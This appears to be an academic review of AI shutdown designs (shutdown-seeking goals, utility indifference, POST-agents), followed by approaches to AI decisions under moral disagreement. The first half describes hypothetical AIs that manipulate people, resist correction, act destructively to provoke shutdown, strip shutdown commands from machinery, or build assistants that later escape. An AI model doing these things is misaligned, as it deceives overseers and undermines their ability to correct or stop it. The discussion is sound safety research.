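Soares and colleagues explore a different design, based on work by one of them, Stuart Armstrong. Utility indifference balances an AI's values so that it does not care whether anyone presses its shutdown button. Let *U*ₙ measure how well an outcome serves the AI's normal goal and *U*ₛ how well it serves the goal of shutting down. The AI takes an action *a*, and then people either press the button or leave it alone. It assigns the outcome a value of:

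- *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button;
- *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*) if somebody does.

The correction is

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | no press; *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | press; *a*],

where E means the expected value. If the AI expects 10 from its normal goal when it stays on and 1 from shutting down, *f* is 9 and both cases are worth 10. Any action that makes staying on more valuable raises the value of a press by the same amount. Once somebody has pressed the button, the correction is fixed, so the AI does best by shutting down. Soares and colleagues prove that such an AI will not pay any cost, however small, merely to change the probability of a press.

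Goldstein and Robinson concede too much when they accept that this design avoids manipulation, which they call its main advantage over theirs. An indifferent AI chooses its first action as if nobody were going to press the button, and this can lead to strange plans. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the AI gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It values watching the toss at 5, but it values building a small arm that presses the button on tails at 10, because the button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. An AI that could not reach its button might commit itself to acting destructively if it had bad luck, so that people would press the button. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about possibilities might fix this, but they leave the idea for later work.

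Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt describe another failure in *Human Control* (2023). In their model, a person is equally likely to want an AI on or off, and asks for shutdown exactly when they want it, unless the AI manipulates them. The indifferent AI gains from manipulating the person because this raises the reward it expects if it stays on. It then obeys the instruction it receives, but that instruction may no longer match what the person wants. The resulting utility is −1/4, no better than shutting down. An indifferent AI may therefore still manipulate people, though it has less reason to do so than a shutdown-seeking one.

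Goldstein and Robinson have the stronger case on ease of training. They think it would be much harder to train an AI to balance two goals exactly than to reward it for shutting down. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that designers may not know the expected value of the normal goal when they build the AI, and that an AI taking many actions would need corrections for every partial history.

Both designs need a definition of shutdown, however. Soares and colleagues ask how an AI should shut down if it is in the middle of constructing a building. Stopping all its machines immediately might endanger people nearby, but taking the building down would keep parts of the AI running for hours or days. An AI that wanted only to shut down would have no reason of its own to make the site safe first.

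The designs also differ in corrigibility. An indifferent AI lets people press a button that replaces its normal goal with shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson admit that their AI might resist losing its shutdown goal, because without it the AI would be less likely to shut down. They argue that it doesn't need to be corrigible to be safe, since it will still let people turn it off. This is plausible if developers have given it the right goal, because they can switch it off and build a replacement. If it has instead learned a worse goal, such as ensuring that nobody can ever restart it, it may resist correction and may have been preparing to be shut down.

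### AIs that create other AIs

A shutdown-seeking AI might build other AIs that do not share its goal. Goldstein and Robinson imagine telling one that it can shut down only after producing enough paperclips. It might then create AIs that specialise in parts of the work, and these could be dangerous.

Utility indifference has the same weakness. Soares and colleagues prove that an indifferent AI writing software for construction machinery will leave out the machines' shutdown command if doing so improves its normal results even slightly, however bad the consequences would be after the shutdown button was pressed.

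Goldstein and Robinson reply that an AI designing another AI is in much the same position as a human developer. It will worry that its creation may learn the wrong goal or pursue the right one in a harmful way, so it will want a safe design. Since a shutdown goal suits any task, it may well give its creation that goal.

Gwern, a commenter on the draft, objected that nothing in the AI's goal gives it a reason to care what another AI does. He added that systems without the shutdown goal would tend to survive and spread, partly because people would try to remove an annoying safety mechanism. Another commenter described an AI that builds a research assistant in return for access to its shutdown button. The first AI keeps the assistant under control while people check the work, then shuts down, leaving the assistant free to start working on its escape.

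These objections are stronger than the reply. Human developers have to live with the consequences of what they build, whereas a shutdown-seeking AI needs the AIs it builds to behave only until it is shut down. Developers could refuse to open the safe until every AI it had built was also shut down, but they would have to find them all.

### Agents that do not care how long they run

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) remarks in passing that agents that seek shutdown are "unlikely to be of much use", and cites Goldstein and Robinson for the opposite view. The remark does not address their idea of exchanging shutdown for work. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent. A POST-agent may prefer one life to another of the same length, but has no preference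 between lives of different lengths.

A POST-agent's lack of preference between a long life and a short one is different from valuing them equally. Thornley compares it to having no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. Adding chocolate chips makes the mint better, but you may still have no preference between it and the pistachio. Likewise, making a long life better does not lead a POST-agent to prefer it to a short one.

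In Thornley's main example, an agent that likes paperclips can allow or resist shutdown. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of a short life with 1 paperclip and a 10% chance of a long life with 3. If it resists, it gets one fewer paperclip for each length of life but is more likely to have a long one, with a 10% chance of a short life with 0 paperclips and a 90% chance of a long life with 2. Resisting gives 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing gives 1.2, so an ordinary maximiser resists. A POST-agent compares only lives of the same length. Allowing shutdown gives it more paperclips in a short life (1 rather than 0) and in a long one (3 rather than 2), so it allows shutdown.

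The proof assumes, among other things, that resisting shutdown has some downside for the agent. A POST-agent will not give anything up to stay on, and for the same reason it will not give anything up to be turned off, so it should have no motive to provoke people into shutting it down when doing so has a downside. To train such agents, Thornley proposes reducing their reward when they repeatedly choose to run for the same length of time. He and his co-authors found that this worked well in simple reinforcement-learning agents.

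Thorstad argues that POST has a high safety tax. He discusses a 2026 experiment in which Carissa Cullen and co-authors trained agents to collect coins in a simple game. In his illustration, the game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, which would give it time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button. A POST-trained agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one, so it collects fewer coins on average, and the loss can be arbitrarily large if the long game offers enough coins. Cullen and co-authors know that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word, since it judges an agent against the best result for each length of game. Thorstad thinks that whether such a tax is worth accepting depends on how likely AIs are to resist shutdown in the first place.

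Thorstad cites Goldstein and Robinson's proposal but does not assess it, and his example does not apply to it directly. If developers let a shutdown-seeking AI switch itself off in return for both coins, it would have a reason to press the button and play the long game. Such an AI's tax comes from the work it leaves undone when it finds an easier way to shut down.

Part of Thorstad's discussion supports the case for shutdown-seeking AI. He leaves out Thornley's requirement that an AI not cause its own shutdown, because he does not assume it is wrong for an AI to encourage shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. An AI that asked people to turn it off because it had become dangerous would be helping them. But an AI that became dangerous so that people would turn it off could also meet his conditions, since it would shut down on request and never try to prevent the request.

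## How an AI should decide when people disagree about morality

Beneficial goal misalignment lets developers give an AI a goal that nobody else shares, but an AI that works for people will still face decisions they disagree about. A self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash, for example, may have to choose between endangering its passengers and endangering pedestrians. In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, Robinson (2023) asks how an AI should make such decisions.

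Robinson imagines an AI Decider, an all-purpose AI whose decisions affect people in morally significant ways. It can face any decision with any amount of information, so the limits of particular machines do not matter. For simplicity, she assumes that everyone knows whom a decision affects, that these people count equally and that nobody else's view matters. She also assumes that the AI can decide in better and worse ways, but not that it has moral obligations. She thinks that keeping AI away from all contested decisions would give up most of its benefits. Even an AI that only gave advice would affect people.

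### Facts, preferences and morality

Alice and Bob both want to see a film, but Alice believes the cinema is open and Bob believes it is closed. If the AI Decider cannot find out who is right, it can use their beliefs as evidence, put the chance that the cinema is open at 50%, and tell them to stay at home or check. If it knows the cinema is closed, it has no reason to send them there out of respect for Alice's mistaken belief.

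Carla and Dan are planning a holiday together, but she wants to ski and he wants to snorkel. Neither is mistaken about anything, so an AI should look for a fair compromise. The AI would be wrong to choose skiing on the grounds that skiing is better.

Emma and Fred disagree about whether they must give their holiday money to charity. Emma thinks that people who can afford to help have a strong obligation to do so, and Fred thinks they have no such obligation. They may disagree about this even if their preferences are the same, with both wanting the holiday equally and wanting to go only if it is morally permissible. Robinson assumes that there is a truth about who is right. She says that if there are no moral facts, compromise may be the only approach that makes sense.

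Given that assumption, she sees three ways to handle the dispute. A moral solution applies a moral theory or principle and largely ignores who believes what. A compromise solution uses a procedure to find a fair outcome based on people's views. An epistemic solution treats their views as evidence of the moral truth. She sorts seven approaches from the literature into these three types.

| Solution | Approach | What the AI Decider does |
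|---|---|---|
| Moral | True moral theory | Applies the theory its designers think is true |
| Moral | Agreement | Applies principles that people do agree on, perhaps human rights |
| Moral | Hypothetical agreement | Applies principles that people would agree on in idealised conditions, such as not knowing their own place in society |
| Compromise | Social choice | Combines people's views by voting or a similar method |
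| Compromise | Multiobjective optimisation | Treats people's moral judgements as a set of goals and pursues them all at once |
| Epistemic | Moral uncertainty | Gives each moral view a probability and hedges between them |
| Epistemic | Reflective equilibrium | Builds a coherent moral view that keeps as many of people's judgements as possible |

*Moral Disagreement and Artificial Intelligence* (Robinson 2021), an earlier conference paper, included only two kinds of solution, epistemic ones and "political" ones that aim at a fair compromise. Robinson added the moral solutions later.

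### Hedging and voting

The most popular rule for acting under moral uncertainty is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means choosing the option with the highest expected moral value. Robinson applies it to Emma and Fred without numbers, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the AI Decider gives each of them a 0.5 chance of being right, and that wrongly keeping the money would be a moral loss of 100 and needlessly giving it away a loss of 10. Keeping it then has an expected loss of 0.5 × 100 = 50 and giving it away has an expected loss of 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the AI tells them to give it away.

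The AI would give the same advice whenever Emma's chance of being right was above 1 in 11. If only one person in ten agreed with her, and the AI used this share as its probability, the expected loss would be 10 for keeping the money and 9 for giving it. The AI would therefore side with the minority, whereas a majority vote on the same opinions would let everyone keep their money.

Other compromises are more like hedging. Robinson compares someone who thinks health and taste both matter in food with someone who thinks only one matters but does not know which. Both will choose meals that are reasonably healthy and tasty. The uncertain person does so to avoid the risk of choosing a meal that is slightly healthier but tastes awful.

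### Why the choice is hard

Robinson considers moral solutions the weakest. Designers who want to apply the true moral theory can only apply the one they believe is true, which is risky when people disagree about which theory that is. She found hardly anyone who recommends this. Looking for agreement is safer but often leaves the dispute unsettled. Even if everyone accepted consequentialism, the view that the right choice depends on its consequences, they would probably disagree about which version to use.

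Hypothetical agreement is easier to find, because designers can imagine idealised people who lack whatever causes the dispute. They might argue that self-interested people who did not know their place in society would choose cars that minimise harm and give passengers no special weight. Critics could reply that such people would choose something else, or that their choice has little authority over real people, most of whom may want cars that favour passengers. Robinson therefore recommends both kinds of agreement only as a first step, to reduce the disagreement before another method deals with the rest.

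Robinson does not think the usual practical and moral considerations decide between compromise and epistemic solutions. The need for public acceptance seems to favour compromise, since people may refuse to use self-driving cars if they reject the cars' ethics. She replies that no compromise can guarantee acceptance, and that an epistemic solution might do as well if it gave everyone an equal say. The second claim is doubtful for expected choiceworthiness. In the example with one supporter in ten, everyone's opinion has equal weight as evidence, but the minority wins because ignoring its view risks a larger loss. The other nine may find that harder to accept than losing a vote.

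If anything, predictability favours moral solutions, because the decisions of an AI that compromises or hedges depend on whose views it takes in. On safety, Robinson gives the example of an AI that follows total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total well-being, and decides to fill the world with as many people as it can hold. An AI that used social choice would find the plan unpopular. She suggests that a hedging AI might avoid it too, but acknowledges in a footnote that this first impression may be wrong.

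The footnote is justified because, under total utilitarianism, leaving all those people uncreated is an enormous loss, and a large enough loss can outweigh a tiny probability. In the holiday example, a view with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right would decide the matter if the loss from keeping the money were 10,000 on that view. Social choice has dangers too. Robinson cites Seth Baum's warning that a society has no single combined view, because different ways of combining opinions give different results, and that some of these results could be catastrophic.

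Robinson concludes only that epistemic solutions are at least as likely as compromises to reach the moral truth. They might seem more likely to reach it, because they aim at it, but defenders of voting can appeal to the wisdom of crowds. Robinson notes, however, that a vote on the correct theory of physics would produce an inaccurate "folk physics", and morality may be similar.

People also disagree about whether moral facts exist, and they may disagree about how to decide in the face of such disagreement. If the right method is itself a moral matter, no method can satisfy the principle that a decision should not presuppose any contested moral claim. This includes compromise, which may look neutral because it seems to follow that principle.

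### Moral risk

Robinson argues that the AI Decider should decide in whatever way best minimises moral risk, which combines the chance of being morally wrong with what would be lost by being wrong. An option that every plausible moral theory permits carries very little moral risk. Destroying the world to end all suffering carries massive moral risk, because it would also end all happiness.

Designers cannot avoid some moral risk, because they have to choose a kind of solution, a version of it and a way of carrying it out without complete agreement or certainty about any of these. The risk of each choice depends partly on the evidence the AI uses. Robinson thinks it may be much riskier to infer people's healthcare preferences from their Amazon purchases and combine them by social choice than to seek reflective equilibrium among moral philosophers' views on the right to free healthcare. But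 seeking reflective equilibrium could be the riskier approach if the AI had better information about preferences and worse evidence from the philosophers.

Robinson doubts that epistemic solutions carry the least moral risk, even though they are built to hedge against error, because people who disagree about morality often also disagree about what counts as good moral evidence. Alice and Bob can settle their factual dispute by walking to the cinema, but Emma and Fred have no comparable test for their moral one. Designers may be less sure how to gather and use moral evidence than they are about some of the disputed moral claims.

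The same difficulty limits her own proposal. Someone who is confident that morality is about satisfying preferences will see little risk in an AI that does only that, while someone less confident will think it reckless. Designers cannot settle who is right about the risk without judging how likely the theory is to be true and how bad it would be to follow it if it is false, and these are contested moral judgements. Robinson accepts that minimising moral risk does not by itself select any of the seven approaches, but she hopes supporters of all three kinds of solution could still agree on it as a more fundamental aim.

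That hope may be too optimistic. Weighing the chance of a moral mistake against how bad it would be is very close to what a hedging AI does, so designers who follow her principle would be applying something much like an epistemic solution to their own choice. Someone who thinks people should settle such questions together could object that a fair procedure matters even when another option is less risky. Robinson could answer that unfairness is a moral loss and should count as part of the risk, but designers would then need to decide how much it counts.

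### The AI-design regress

Robinson uses a dispute about seatbelts to show how disagreement can spread from a rule to the method for settling it. Some people think a law requiring seatbelts is morally necessary because it would save lives, while others find it repugnant because it limits freedom. The AI Decider may be uncertain who is right but sure that it should settle the matter by social choice.

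If people also disagree about which method to use, the AI needs a way of choosing one. It could treat their opinions about methods as evidence, work out that social choice has the highest expected choiceworthiness, and then use it to combine their opinions about seatbelts. The result might be a compromise law with only a small fine. But someone could also object to choosing the method by expected choiceworthiness, and any answer would rely on a further method. Robinson writes that the AI will have to start somewhere, however many levels of disagreement there are.

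Robinson takes up the problem of where to start in a later paper, *The AI-design regress* (2025, published online in July 2024). According to the abstract, designers should avoid arbitrary choices when people disagree about moral decisions and about the methods for making them. She argues that this leads to a regress, and that existing strategies for a parallel problem stop it in places that are either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement. She proposes a new strategy for AI designers that she considers better, but the abstract does not describe it.

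Metanormativists face the parallel problem. These philosophers think that a person unsure about morality should use a higher-order principle to decide what to do. Robinson had already worked on whether moral uncertainty affects what people ought to do. In a paper listed by PhilPeople, she discusses "Excluders", who hold that it does not, although uncertainty about ordinary facts does.

Excluders face the difficulty that uncertainty about ordinary facts can depend on moral uncertainty. If you are sure that a friend will do whatever is right tomorrow but unsure what is right, you are also unsure what she will do. Robinson examines whether this dependence is a decisive problem for excluders.

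If the Excluders are right, a person who is unsure about charity ought to do what morality actually requires, and the regress never starts. This does not help a designer, who still has to choose what to build. The designer can only program the theory he or she believes. This is the moral solution, and Robinson found hardly anyone willing to recommend it.

Tarsney (2019), in *Metanormative Regress*, a draft of a paper published in 2024, looks for a way to stop the regress without giving up higher-order principles. The philosopher Christian Tarsney considers an agent who can reason without limit but is still uncertain which principles are correct. His argument runs roughly as follows:

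- The agent may choose an option only if some true principle that applies to her permits it.
- Suppose that no principle applies to her unless she accepts it. If she has any credence in a rival that forbids the option, she needs a higher-order principle to deal with her doubt.
- A reasonable agent has some such doubt at every level.
- She would therefore never be permitted to do anything, which is absurd.

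Tarsney concludes that at least one principle must apply to people whether or not they accept it. He considers several ways to avoid this conclusion. One is that the principles might converge, so that above some level every principle the agent finds at all plausible permits the same options. Philip Trammell showed that they do converge if, among other things, each principle gives every option a value strictly between the highest and lowest values from the level below, so that the disagreement keeps narrowing. But many popular principles do not meet this condition, and even under Trammell's assumptions, agreement may take infinitely many levels.

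Andrew Sepielli proposes another solution, that an agent may act on a principle if she is not consciously doubting it. He would not bet his life on the names of his guitar strings, but he can play a chord without thinking. He admits that this explains how people manage to act despite their doubts, but not why it is safe to ignore those doubts.

In place of these, Tarsney proposes that only the enkratic principle has authority regardless of anyone's beliefs. This is roughly the principle that a rational person acts in line with her own beliefs about what she ought to do. It applies however uncertain she is about morality, because it governs how she should respond to that uncertainty. His working version is to maximise expected choiceworthiness.

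A designer could adopt this answer by programming an AI to maximise expected choiceworthiness and ignore objections to the rule. But Tarsney defends the rule as a requirement of individual rationality, and an AI Decider acts on behalf of many people. Those who wanted a vote could fairly complain that the designer had stopped the regress arbitrarily. Waiting for convergence would avoid this complaint, but the AI would have to collect people's opinions about methods for choosing methods, and so on without end, and few people have such opinions.

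### Other recent answers

A different response is to reduce the number of decisions that have to be the same for everyone. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, treat lasting disagreement as normal and want AI to be designed to manage conflict instead of unifying people's morals. They recommend that AI systems fit their context, let communities customise them, keep adapting and answer to several centres of authority. This could work well for moderating online communities, which can have different rules. It would help less with self-driving cars, because people with different values share the same roads.

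Lloyd (2024), in *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining*, starts from the risk that an AI will pursue objectives that reflect only some people's values. Bargaining is a compromise solution in Robinson's sense. Unlike a simple majority vote, it can let a group give way on matters it cares little about in return for concessions on those it cares about most. The regress can also arise here, because people may disagree about who should take part in the bargain and what should happen if it fails.

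Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, ask what could give people good reason to accept an AI's decision when they reasonably disagree with it. People might have reason to think the AI is probably right, as passengers do with a pilot, or they might accept the procedure behind the decision as legitimate, as voters do with an election. Schuster and Kilov argue that three common ways of training AI provide neither reason. The two reasons closely match Robinson's epistemic and compromise solutions, though Schuster and Kilov do not cite her work.

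One approach is crowdsourcing, in which an AI learns from many people's moral judgements. Its supporters can appeal to the Condorcet jury theorem, under which a majority is more reliable than its members if each is more likely than not to be right. For example, if three people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, so combining their judgements makes the result less reliable.

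An AI that has learned from clear photographs of Barack Obama may recognise him in a blurred one, and developers can test this on photographs whose subject they know. Schuster and Kilov point out that developers have no such independent check for a controversial moral question. If most people wrongly thought that cars should endanger the old to protect the young, an AI trained on their views would learn their mistake.

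Crowdsourcing also falls short of a democratic decision. In a referendum on whether a history of drug abuse should affect someone's place in the queue for an organ, voters can debate the policy and know what their votes mean. People who judge a series of imaginary transplant cases do not know what policy the AI will learn from them. Schuster and Kilov find similar faults in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards an AI based on how people compare its outputs. The usual methods treat disagreement between these people as noise, so the majority's view tends to prevail.

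In constitutional AI, developers write down principles for the system to learn. Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose principles for its chatbot, and they cast 38,252 votes. Schuster and Kilov praise the attempt but argue that voting on principles is not enough. Suppose people voted that an AI sentencing adviser should put the common good above individual preferences, and it then recommended long prison terms for minor drug offences. The voters could object that they had no way to foresee this, and that nobody could fully explain how the AI got from the principle to the recommendation.

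Schuster and Kilov suggest holding AI to account the way democracies do unelected officials. AI systems would be subject to indirect democratic oversight and have to give reasonable justifications that people could challenge. They add that these justifications must reflect how the AI actually decided, since a system could make up good reasons afterwards.

This proposal is more practical than asking everyone to agree on a method, but it doesn't avoid the regress. Schuster and Kilov use "reasonable" to mean coherent and compatible with basic liberal values such as tolerance and individual rights, so they take those values as fixed. They reject crowdsourcing partly because someone could fundamentally oppose making public decisions that way, but someone could be just as opposed to letting an AI recommend prison sentences, however well officials oversee it.
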